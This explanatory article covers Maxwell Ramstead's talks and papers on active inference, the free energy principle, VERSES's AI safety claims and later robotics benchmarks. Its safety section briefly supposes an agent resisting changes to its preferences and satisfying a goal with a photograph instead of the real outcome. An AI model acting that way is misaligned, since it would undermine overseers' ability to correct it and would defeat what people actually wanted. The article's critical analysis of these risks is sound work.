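# Maxwell Ramstead's talks and interviews on active inference and safe AI

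## Who Maxwell Ramstead is, and the theory behind the talks

Maxwell Ramstead is a philosopher and a theorist of the free energy principle, the mathematical claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings will look as if it models them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. Ramstead has worked on extending it, first to bodies and cultures and later to artificial intelligence, and has explained it in seminars, lectures and podcasts since at least 2019. In the talks on AI, Ramstead argues that engineers should build machines from explicit models of the world, which people can inspect and share. Much of the argument relies on probability theory that is more ordinary than its vocabulary suggests.

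Ramstead trained in philosophy. The doctoral defence was at McGill University in Montreal on 18 June 2019, according to the speaker's biography in *Active Inference Across Scales* (2019), the announcement of a seminar at the University of Waterloo. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), Ramstead recalls meeting Friston in May 2016 and thanks him as one of the PhD supervisors. During the doctorate, Ramstead made frequent research visits to University College London, where Friston works.

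By July 2023 Ramstead was Director of Research at VERSES, an AI company. According to the biography for an undated Lisbon seminar, *Information and dynamics*, the team there worked on knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts) and on software agents that reason over them. Ramstead later co-founded Noumenal Labs. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial for Friston's 65th birthday, lists Ramstead's affiliations as Noumenal Labs and UCL's Queen Square Institute of Neurology. Since at least 2023, then, Ramstead has argued for this kind of AI while working for firms that want to build it. Listeners should know about this commercial interest, though the arguments may still be good.

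### The talks and what survives of them

The main appearances up to early 2024 are these:

- **21 October 2019:** the Waterloo seminar. An abstract and a biography survive as text.
- **October 2021 to January 2022:** podcast clips of streams about two of Ramstead's papers, from the Active Inference Institute, a community of researchers and enthusiasts. These are recordings with one-line descriptions.
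- **15 July 2023:** Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Physics of Survival* (2023), a long podcast interview. There is a recording, a set of show notes with chapter times, and a partial transcription of Ramstead's answers.
- **10 February 2024:** "Theories of Consciousness", an event in the listing on the Pari Center's *Maxwell Ramstead* page. The listing consists of a title and a date.

Ramstead gave the Lisbon seminar at some point during his years at VERSES, and only an abstract of it is available. From 2025 his talks focus on language models, and the latest is a lecture at Twente in September 2026.

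The show notes for the 2023 interview turn the principle into advice for survival, which is a different and much stronger claim than Ramstead made. They present it as an "existential imperative" by which systems must keep surprise down or dissolve into disorder. Ramstead told the interviewer, Keith Duggar, that the principle does not list things that a system does *in order to* exist. It starts from the observation that some things do exist, separate from their environment but coupled to it, and describes what must then be true of them.

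### The early talks

The Waterloo seminar opened with the old puzzle of how an organism keeps itself within a narrow range of states for years when, under the second law of thermodynamics, ordered things decay. In his abstract, Ramstead answers with active inference, a way of modelling or building agents that perceive and act by updating beliefs under one explicit model of the world. On this account, an organism's body and actions encode expectations about the world, and the organism acts to make them come true.

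The central construct of the seminar was the Markov blanket, the set of boundary states through which the inside and the outside of a system influence each other. Blankets can nest. A cell has one, as do the organ that contains it and the whole person, and Ramstead proposed extending the series to culture. The abstract slightly oversells this as an answer to questions "usually left to philosophers", such as what it means to exist at all. Five years later, in the encyclopedia entry *The Free Energy Principle*, Ramstead (2024) called the same construct a "stipulative definition" of a thing. A stipulation can be very useful to a modeller, but it wouldn't persuade a philosopher who doubted that statistical separation is what makes something a thing.

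Waterloo filed the seminar under artificial intelligence, though the abstract focuses on living things and does not mention machines. The thesis has the same focus. Ramstead argues there that the boundaries of cognitive systems are "multiple, nested, and interest-relative", meaning that where a mind stops depends partly on what a researcher is trying to explain. For different purposes, the right unit can be a brain, a person with a notebook, or a village.

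One chapter of the thesis, "Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems", applies this to organisms that alter their surroundings and then adapt to the changes. For example, walkers wear a footpath into a field, and later walkers follow it. If the mathematics fits a group and its shared surroundings as well as it fits a brain, one can describe the group as a single system with expectations of its own. The later proposal for networks of people and machines depends on describing groups this way.

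Two of the Active Inference Institute's streams covered the journal article version of this chapter. Clips from them appeared as *Variational Ecology- 7.1.2* (2021) on 16 December 2021 and *Variational Ecology- 7.2.1* (2022) on 11 January 2022. Two more streams covered "A tale of two densities", with clips running from *Enactive Inference- 6.1.1* (2021) on 18 October to *Enactive Inference- 6.2.1* (2021) on 3 November. The streams may be older than the clips. The entries identify the papers but list no speakers, so they are evidence that a community was studying Ramstead's work, but not of anything Ramstead said.

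The second paper is the better guide to the philosophy. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) complain that other writers have systematically misrepresented two of the theory's basic objects. These are the generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce what an agent observes, and the variational density, the agent's current belief about those causes. The paper's subtitle is "Active inference is enactive inference". This is a bold claim because enactivism holds that minds arise from a living body's activity in its world, not from processing information, and active inference looks like information processing.

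Many enactivists rejected the proposed merger. By the time of the Lisbon seminar, Ramstead's tone had hardened. In the abstract, he describes the supposed conflict between dynamical and information-theoretic accounts of the mind as "mathematically speaking, a nonstarter" and attributes it to ideology. It seems fair for an enactivist to ask whether a mathematical equivalence can settle what a mind *is*, since people can agree that two descriptions imply each other and still disagree about which one explains the other.

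### The theory, with one wet lawn

Parr and colleagues introduce the generative model with a simple example, the linear equation that brain-imaging researchers use. In this equation, the signal at each point of a scan is the sum of the experimental conditions, each multiplied by an unknown weight, plus noise. The researcher infers the unobserved weights from the signal.

A smaller example is enough to explain the rest. Someone wakes up, sees wet grass through the window and wonders whether it rained. The hidden cause, *s*, is rain or no rain, and the observation, *o*, is the state of the grass. The generative model consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior, *p(s)*, is the probability the person gives each cause before looking, which is 0.3 for rain. The likelihood, *p(o|s)*, is the probability of each observation given the cause. Grass is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2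 without it, since sprinklers or dew can also wet it. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a joint probability for every pairing of cause and observation, which fully specifies the model.

The person has no direct access to last night's weather, only to the light that reaches the eye. Parr and colleagues divide everything into four sets of states: external (the weather), sensory (the eye), active (the muscles) and internal (the brain). The sensory and active states form the Markov blanket. Given those states, knowing more about the weather would not help anyone predict the brain's state. In the 2023 interview, Ramstead stressed that this depends heavily on sparse connections. In a gas where everything is coupled to everything else, no one can pick out a separate thing.

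Ramstead added that "the whole is much less than the sum of its parts", since an engine works only because its design stops the pistons from moving in most of the ways they could. Unlike pistons, people who join a larger system might object to such limits, and the engine example doesn't show whether they would.

Bayes' rule gives the exact updated belief about rain after seeing wet grass. The probability of rain and wet grass together is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of wet grass without rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of wet grass is therefore 0.41, and the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The surprise, or "surprisal", of the wet grass measures how unexpected it was, and equals −ln 0.41, or about 0.89 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

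With two hypotheses anybody can do this sum. With thousands of interacting causes, the total runs over every combination of them and quickly becomes impossible to compute. The way round is to start with some trial belief, *q(s)*, and adjust it to lower a quantity that *is* computable. This is variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s)||p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first term, complexity, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior and is zero if it hasn't moved. The second term, accuracy, is the log-probability of the observation, averaged over the belief. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so a belief gets a low (good) score if it explains what the agent saw without moving further from the prior than it has to.

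Here is the wet lawn under four beliefs. The figures are in nats.

| Belief in rain | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (keep the prior) | 0.00 | −1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 (exact answer) | 0.27 | −0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.96 | −0.18 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 (certain) | 1.20 | −0.11 | 1.31 |

A belief that ignores the grass has zero complexity but explains the observation badly. A belief of 0.95 gains 0.44 nats of accuracy over the exact answer, but its complexity is 0.69 nats higher, so its free energy is higher overall. Complete certainty gives a higher free energy than ignoring the grass. Free energy is lowest at the exact answer, 0.66, where it equals the surprise, 0.89. This is because F can be rewritten as −ln p(o) + KL[q(s)||p(s|o)], the surprise plus the distance between the trial belief and the exact one. This distance is never negative, so free energy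 can never fall below surprise. An agent that reduces free energy therefore moves toward the right belief without computing it directly.

In the 2023 interview Ramstead gave the decomposition the other way round, "roughly speaking", as "predictive accuracy minus complexity". That is free energy with its sign reversed, which one maximises; minimising it would favour inaccurate and complicated beliefs. Friston's *The Physics of ‘As If’* also uses the reversed form, for the logarithm of a model's evidence. Ramstead made the kind of slip people make when talking, but was right that free energy acts as an Occam's razor, because it penalises a model for each extra degree of freedom it uses to explain the data.

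Machine learning engineers call free energy with its sign reversed the evidence lower bound, and they have long trained models by maximising it. Ramstead writes in the encyclopedia entry that the two fields "pick out exactly the same quantity". So minimising free energy does not by itself separate active inference from the mainstream AI that the talks contrast it with. If something does, it has to be the explicit generative model, or what happens when the agent can act.

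Action is the second way to reduce error. The person at the window has settled on 0.66, and no further change of mind will bring free energy below 0.89 while the grass stays wet. Under the same model, dry grass has a probability of 0.59 and a surprise of only 0.53, so an agent that could dry the lawn could lower its free energy by doing so. Parr and colleagues say more generally that an agent can change its beliefs to fit its sensory data or change the data to fit its model. They apply this even to movement, where the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and reflexes then raise the arm to match.

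An active inference agent acts to bring about whatever its model makes probable, so its priors play the role that goals or rewards play in other designs. This appeals to anyone who hopes to learn an agent's goals by inspecting its model, but it also means that a mistake in the priors gives the agent a mistaken goal.

Free energy is a function of observations, and an agent has no observations of the future. To plan, it must instead score each possible course of action by its *expected* free energy, which balances how much the agent would learn against how likely the outcome is to be one that its model favours. At 0.66, the person might go and look at the road, where no sprinkler reaches, just to find out whether it rained. Parr and colleagues describe scoring actions this way as "an additional move", beyond what follows directly from the free energy principle. Much of what one would want from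 an intelligent machine, including curiosity and foresight, comes from this addition.

The principle itself asks for far less than the person at the window does. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Ramstead wrote with Friston and six others, concerns systems that "look as if" they are estimating the causes of their sensory states. "Belief" here means a probability distribution that an outside observer can read off the system's internal states, and Ramstead counts rocks among the things to which the principle applies. In the 2023 interview Ramstead called this sort of tracking "weak", and denied that it requires little images in the head. Nobody should infer from the principle alone, then, that a system understands anything. (Whether anyone could test the principle is a separate dispute.)

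Ramstead lists two uses for the theory. A scientist can watch a system and work out which generative model best explains its behaviour. An engineer can instead write the generative model first, then solve for the behaviour of an agent that has it. Ramstead's proposals for AI take the second approach.

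## 2022 to 2023: ecosystems of intelligence, transparency and risk

In December 2022, Ramstead and 19 co-authors, all affiliated with VERSES, published his main plan for building machines on this theory in a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022). They propose an ecosystem of intelligence, a network in which people and many specialised artificial agents exchange beliefs, as an alternative to one very large model. They call what the network would achieve "shared intelligence".

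### Intelligence as evidence for a model

They define intelligence as the ability to gather evidence for a generative model of whatever the agent senses. "Evidence" here means the probability that a model assigns to what the agent observes, which was 0.41 for the person looking at the wet lawn. Changing its beliefs brings the agent's estimate of this probability closer to the true value. To raise the probability itself, the agent has to adjust the model, switch to a better one, or act so that its observations fit the model.

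This definition is very broad. The underlying theory covers even rocks, and Friston and colleagues write in a footnote that the inside of a rock "knows" its surroundings are below rock's melting point. They don't count rocks as agents, but it's hard to see how an engineer could use the definition to tell when a machine has become intelligent in the everyday sense. Curiosity is a more useful criterion. In their view, an intelligent agent seeks out whatever would reduce its uncertainty, and AI will be closer to genuine intelligence when it starts asking people questions.

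Their objections to scaling up deep learning start from biology. A school of fish can sense changes in light that no single fish can detect, and a brain is a collective of neurons. They argue that intelligence in nature grows by combining parts that are already competent, while AI companies add data, parameters and layers to a single system. They also object that deep learning systems don't represent their own uncertainty, that training for accuracy alone encourages needless complexity, and that each system must learn from scratch how to divide the world into categories because these systems can't share what they know.

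The biology shows that intelligence *can* grow by combination, but not that it has to. The point about uncertainty seems half right, because a language model gives a probability to each possible next word but usually lacks a measure of uncertainty about its own weights. Friston and colleagues also weaken their own contrast by citing a result that all canonical neural networks minimise free energy. They admit that developers already make many specialised copies of one trained model, which is an exception to their point about sharing, but they set this aside because they want agents that update each other as they go.

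### How agents would share beliefs

The white paper's example is an elephant in a dark room. One person feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and slowly works out what is there. Six people identify it much faster by calling out what they feel, as long as they all understand "tail", "leg" and "trunk" the same way.

In the wet lawn example, suppose a neighbour with a similar lawn reports that it is wet too. Wet grass is 4.5 times as probable after rain as without it (0.9 against 0.2). The first person's belief in rain, 0.66, is odds of about 1.9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.5 gives 8.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. The result is correct only if both people mean the same thing by "rain" and the neighbour's lawn is separate evidence.

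Friston and colleagues describe the full scheme as message passing on a factor graph, a network whose nodes are the pieces of a probability model. For example, one node might hold beliefs about what an object is, and another about where it is. They imagine one vast graph divided into many small ones, each of which is an agent. Two agents can communicate wherever they hold copies of the same node. An agent listens to the messages it expects to learn the most from.

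Each message has to carry the numbers that summarise a belief, a label for the part of the model they concern, and an address showing where they came from. The agents therefore need a common modelling language and protocol, and Friston and colleagues say the first step is to build these. They point to work already under way in a group at the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards.

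IEEE (2025) lists that standard, 2874-2025, as active after its approval on 28 May 2025, and describes it as a way to connect hardware such as drones and robots with software such as AI systems. The Spatial Web Foundation (2025), which developed the base specification, names its two parts as the Hyperspace Modeling Language and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol. VERSES says that authorities could use the protocols to encode the rules of their own jurisdictions. Approval shows that the specification passed review, not that anyone uses it. A drone could also follow a common format for requesting data without holding any probabilistic beliefs.

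### The timetable

Friston and colleagues end with a roadmap. It starts from current AI, which they call stage S0.

| Stage | What the agents do | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: sentient | Act on beliefs, seeking information as well as preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
| S2: sophisticated | Plan by asking what they will believe after acting | Established | 1 year |
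| S3: sympathetic | Take the perspective of users and other agents | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4: shared | Form a collective with people | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions, not conscious. The second stage is more surprising, because Friston and colleagues equate it with artificial general intelligence "in the popular narrative" and cite a 2017 paper as its proof of principle. That paper presented a style of planning, and few people would say that anyone had demonstrated general intelligence in 2017.

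The roadmap doesn't define what has to exist by each date, so it's hard to tell whether a deadline has been missed. But even counting from the revised version of January 2024, the period for the third stage ended in January 2026. In May 2025, VERSES researchers wrote in *AXIOM* that applications of active inference had typically been "confined to small-scale tasks with carefully designed priors". This suggests the field was well behind the roadmap.

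### The efficiency claim

According to the chapter times from Machine Learning Street Talk, about 18 minutes of the two-hour interview in July 2023 covered VERSES's applications and strengths. Another five covered problems with deploying the theory, and under four covered shared knowledge graphs. VERSES's *FEP* page lists the interview among the company's research videos. In an open letter, VERSES also declares that "deep learning is not enough" and offers active inference as a "smarter, safer and more sustainable foundation".

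The partial transcription doesn't cover the chapters on deployment and knowledge graphs, but it includes Ramstead's bold claim that the reason to use active inference is that "it is demonstrably the most efficient machine learning technique". He argued that newer versions of the free energy principle let researchers express a system's computations in terms of the energy needed to read and write each bit.

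The white paper makes a similar argument from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But because this minimum applies to every method of computing, it can't show that active inference software on a real chip gets closer to it than other software does. The white paper also concedes that probabilistic models bring "severe computational challenges", since exact beliefs take so much computation.

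VERSES had not demonstrated the claim by then either. In a later post on benchmark work for 2024, it wrote that it had "set out to demonstrate" the power of active inference. It aimed first to reduce the computation needed for Bayesian inference to a level comparable with ordinary machine learning. A full demonstration would come later, on reinforcement learning problems, in which an agent is trained by reward. In another overview, VERSES named Atari 100k, a standard test of learning games from little experience, as a target.

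The best evidence came in 2025 from AXIOM, a game-playing agent with no neural network. It assigns each pixel to an object, sorts the objects into types, and keeps a library of simple motions such as falling and bouncing. Another part of the model uses the agent's action and the nearest object to predict the next motion and the reward. AXIOM adds a component when its existing ones don't explain a new observation well. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge redundant components.

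The researchers compared it with two strong deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. They didn't use Atari. They built their own suite of ten simple games with single-colour shapes, and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game, ten times over with different random seeds. These are the mean total rewards, with a last column for a version of AXIOM that gets no credit for gaining information:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without curiosity |
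|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM has the highest mean of the three agents in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and ties for the highest in two more. The researchers write that it is better or "on par" in every game, which overstates the results, because it did worse than both rivals on Cross and Drive. The gap between AXIOM and BBF on Drive is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

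In the last column, removing the reward for information raised the mean in eight of ten games, which is awkward for a theory that treats curiosity as part of intelligence. Many of the differences are small, though, compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that curiosity can draw the agent into states that are informative but punishing. Exploration might help over a longer run. The evidence is stronger for the merging step, which keeps the model simple. Without it, the mean fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

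AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also plans, which BBF doesn't, and planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds, so each step takes two to four times as long as BBF's. The paper gives no measurements of energy use.

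Good evidence shows that an active inference agent can learn some simple games from much less experience than two good competing methods. This is an achievement, but it falls far short of showing that active inference is "the most efficient machine learning technique", and it came two years after Ramstead called that claim demonstrable. Efficiency would matter most in robots, which have little power to spare. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) still makes the case for its efficiency there from first principles, and says that robots remain far less capable than animals in open-ended settings.

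### The case for safety

The interview also has a chapter of about ten and a half minutes on existential risk and ethics. The partial transcription includes none of it, so it gives no basis for attributing a position to Ramstead on either subject. A viewer commenting under the Machine Learning Street Talk video mentions a derisive remark about the EU's AI law, but the comment can't establish what the remark was.

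*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) sets out a design for AI that explains itself. Ramstead is listed last of seven authors. In a VERSES press release, he called explanation "crucial for building trust" and described the framework as "potentially revolutionizing how we view and interact with AI".

The paper also covers the EU AI Act, which was then a proposal. Albarracin and colleagues didn't say whether they supported it, but they expected it to require more transparency from high-risk systems, and suggested that new rules might make explainability a condition for deploying any AI at scale. Such a rule would help a company that sells explainable AI.

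They argue that an explicit generative model makes an agent safer. The model's parts are labelled, so a person can read what the agent believes. Further layers let the agent form beliefs about its own beliefs and report them. People can then audit its decisions and find and correct biases or errors.

The proposed architecture has three levels. The first perceives the world and chooses actions. The second takes the first level's conclusions as its data and controls attention, and the third tracks where attention is going. An interface, perhaps a large language model, turns all this into ordinary language. Albarracin and colleagues also published the design as a peer-reviewed conference chapter, but they did not build a system or test any explanations on users. As evidence that such self-reports are possible, they cite earlier models, including one Friston helped to build that reports its emotional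 states.

AXIOM suggests that people can read a model when it is small. Its variables stand for positions, colours and shapes, and the researchers could plot where on the screen the model predicted punishment. But it is readable largely because people built in the assumption that the world consists of objects with these properties. The researchers list such hand-built assumptions as a limitation, and want later versions to learn them from data so that they can handle harder worlds. Nothing would ensure that the categories a model learned for itself matched ones people have names for, so this change could make the approach more general but less transparent. Even when the variables are labelled, Albarracin and colleagues promise legibility only to someone "fluent in the operation of such models".

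In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Kulveit, an alignment researcher, how active inference handles preferences. Kulveit is sympathetic to the project and thinks something like a "physics of intelligent systems" would improve the chances of aligning AI. But he compares the current theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which formulations were equivalent.

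By default, Kulveit said, an active inference system would explore a little and try to make its surroundings more predictable. Nothing in the basic framework makes it do anything useful. Theorists get useful behavior by adding "fixed priors", beliefs that never update. For example, a person's brain never accepts that a low body temperature is normal, so the person acts to get warm. Over a lifetime, the person also learns to expect to be wearing a sweater when it's cold out, and this learned belief becomes "something like a goal".

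This is a problem for an auditor because, although the fixed priors may be short and easy to check, the goals that drive daily behaviour are spread through everything the agent has learned. A preference can also be legible and still be wrong. Filan pointed out that someone who predicts seeing a cup could apparently satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one. In the white paper, too, preferences are over outcomes that the agent observes, so an agent that prefers to see dry grass might dry the lawn or find a photograph of a dry lawn. An auditor could read that preference correctly and still not foresee that the agent would use a photograph.

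Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that language models are black boxes, so their interface puts an opaque system between the readable model and the user. It might describe the agent's beliefs fluently but wrongly. An engineer can, however, check the description against the readable model. If the interface reports that it almost certainly rained, the engineer can look up the actual figure and find 0.66. People who ask an ordinary language model to explain itself have no such figure to look up. Still, somebody has to do the checking, and the second and third levels also make inferences, which can be mistaken.

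AXIOM offers one small example of people correcting an agent. When the researchers changed the colours of objects halfway through a game, the agent treated them as new types, and its performance dipped while it relearned how they moved. Because the researchers could see how it identified objects, they could tell it to go by shape instead, which rescued its performance. According to the argument, people should be able to make this sort of repair. However, the repair helped the agent satisfy the preferences it already had. An agent that judges plans by its present preferences may well give a low score to any future in which someone has changed them, and Albarracin and colleagues don't discuss how to prevent this.

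Agents in a network can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the neighbour never looked outside and is only repeating what the first person said about the wet grass. If the first person counts the report as new evidence, their belief in rain rises from 0.66 to 0.90, even though only one lawn has been observed. After another round it passes 0.97. Message passing avoids this double counting in a network without loops, because each node leaves out what it heard from the recipient. But people and machines that all talk to one another form many loops. An address on each message helps only if it identifies where the evidence first came from, not just who passed it on.

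Friston and colleagues acknowledge some of these dangers. They claim that belief sharing has built-in limits on conformity and eccentricity, but they also cite work in which agents that prefer certain partners form echo chambers. They warn about abuses of power and about biased data, which would bias this kind of AI like any other, and write that such problems "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means". They also expect that regulation and new social policies will be necessary. They are much more careful than VERSES, which credits active inference agents with "intrinsic safety" in its overview.

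## 2025: why language models are said to lack a grip on the physical world

By June 2025, Ramstead had moved to Noumenal Labs, and the white paper's broad objections to deep learning had narrowed to one about language models. That month he discussed it on Machine Learning Street Talk with Jason Fox, a colleague at the company, which aims to put AI into robots. Both guests therefore had a commercial interest in the subject. The interview opens with the question of why anyone would create a physical AI company, and more than four minutes of it are a critique of OpenAI's business model.

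The show's description credits the main argument to both guests and one comparison to Ramstead alone. Its chapter titles give only the conclusions of the other steps, without the reasoning or the speaker's name.

### Shadows and sentences

According to the description, both guests argue that language models are "stuck in data space", meaning that they process patterns in data but don't understand the physical world that produces it. Ramstead compares the models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall, and text and images to the shadows.

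Taken literally, the comparison would imply that people lack a grip on the physical world too. On Ramstead's own theory, every agent sits behind a Markov blanket, so the person with the wet lawn had no direct view of the weather either. But that person could go outside, and one chapter's title, "Defining 'Real': When You Bump Into Things", suggests that the guests think this ability to act is what separates people from language models.

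Suppose a system learns from thousands of records how often rain and wet grass occur together. The records fit both the theory that rain wets the grass and the theory that wet grass somehow brings rain, and more records of the same kind would never show which theory is right. Hosing the lawn would, because it leaves the probability of rain at 0.3 if rain wets the grass but raises it to 0.66 if wet grass brings rain. However, people also write about what happened when they used the hose, so a model trained on text can learn from other people's experiments.

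The guests then argue that language is the wrong way to compress physical information. "The mug is near the edge of the table" tells a person enough to move the mug, but leaves out the distance, weight and friction that a robot's hand has to deal with. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a relevant test on a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that also takes images, succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it controlled the robot from vision. When it had to choose from a set of fixed motions by reading descriptions of them, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Fixed motions also limit a robot, so the text may not explain the whole gap. The result still fits what the guests said about language, but it counts against what they said about language models, because a language model controlled the robot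 successfully from vision.

The guests then argue that static datasets run out, and that people ground language models. Companies train the models on people's preferences between answers, and those people have physical experience, such as touching wet grass. On this view, human preferences are the models' only tie to reality. That seems too strong even for 2025, because developers also train models on programs that a computer runs, and whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, though a running program is only a very small part of the physical world.

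The argument ends with the claim that "there is no general intelligence", only specialised skill. This seems inconsistent with the 2022 white paper, which included general intelligence in its timetable.

### Language models with bodies

One way to test the critique is to have a language model control a robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

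OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

If grounding is the link between a model's internal states and the things they are about, Astra has a lot of it. Otherwise it couldn't keep pressing the right keys in rooms it had never seen. The practice episodes also weaken the point about static datasets, since the models gathered their own data by acting, even if they stored it in notes. The main limit is that a simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in, so a model could do well there and still struggle with real cloth and friction.

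Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. 量子位's Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test in which the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which every model had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system with an architecture dedicated to robot control. This poses a problem for the claim that only specialised skill exists. Ramstead and Fox could reply that a language model is just a large bundle of skills, but that bundle still outperforms the specialised systems at the work they were designed for. Playground adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

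The trial at Mercedes-Benz used a different kind of system, Google DeepMind's new vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the humanoid Apollo 2 worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success.

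These were real brackets in working factories, so the worry about simulators doesn't apply. But Google has not disclosed the number of attempts. If there were only 25, with 24 successes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. The task was also narrow. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved its performance, and that little of the improvement was lost on the real line.

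The trial therefore supports part of what Ramstead and Fox said. Specialised training helped, and the robot combined two models, one to track the workflow and another to move the arms and hands. But the trial doesn't support the idea that companies must abandon mainstream deep learning to handle physical objects.

The evidence on the other side comes from pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

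A system with a firm grip on a scene shouldn't miscount mugs, so this partly supports the critique. However, Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. Only 16 of the 544 prompts are about common sense and basic physics. A person with poor eyesight can also miscount objects without being cut off from the world. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top scorer was GPT-6.2 Astra, which also led the humanoid test.

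*TuringSpace* (2026) offers a closer match to Plato's cave. Of 380 failures by three leading models on interactive spatial puzzles, it attributes 152 (40%) to misjudging size, distance or position in a flat image. One model, asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, put the nearest first because it looked largest, which is very much like taking a shadow for the thing that casts it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures from 24 models and also finds that perception is the largest source, at 53%, compared with 5% for abstract reasoning.

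In June 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could do much with a body. By late 2026 they could do quite a lot, though they still made basic mistakes in interpreting pictures.

### A marketplace of models

Noumenal's alternative, which the show's description calls a "marketplace of models", would let a robot select specialised parts and combine them as needed. Unlike the ecosystem of 2022, which was a network for exchanging beliefs, it would supply whole skills.

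A robot that knows how to carry boxes but has never encountered a dishwasher could "phone a friend", in the words of one chapter title, by loading models of racks and wet plates from the marketplace and combining them with its existing model of its own arms. It could then add what it learned by trying to the marketplace. Another chapter covers data collection by a community, which is meant to supply the physical data that nobody can scrape from the web. Contributors would presumably own the data and models they supply, since a marketplace needs sellers.

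Small models are cheaper to run and easier to inspect than one huge model, but the humanoid test suggests that a language model can get some of the same benefit by saving and reusing code from practice. Like the agents of 2022, parts from different makers would need a shared vocabulary, starting with what counts as a plate and where the plate ends.

### Finding objects in raw motion

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead look for a way to identify objects without prior labels. Both list Noumenal Labs as an affiliation.

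Beck and Ramstead begin with a problem for their own theory. Every element of a system has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one isn't enough to make something an object. Other theorists have required the blanket to stay attached to the same matter, but this excludes flames, which move through their fuel, and still counts any stretch of unlit fuse as an object. Beck and Ramstead propose choosing the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

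Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. At each moment it labels every element as environment, boundary or interior. It also summarises the three groups with hidden variables, *s*, *b* and *z*, which change from one step to the next like this:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z

z′ = A₆b + A₇z

The full version adds constants and noise. The interior, *z*, doesn't appear in the first equation, and the environment, *s*, doesn't appear in the third, so each can affect the other only through the boundary. Similarly, an element can't go from the environment to the interior without first being part of the boundary.

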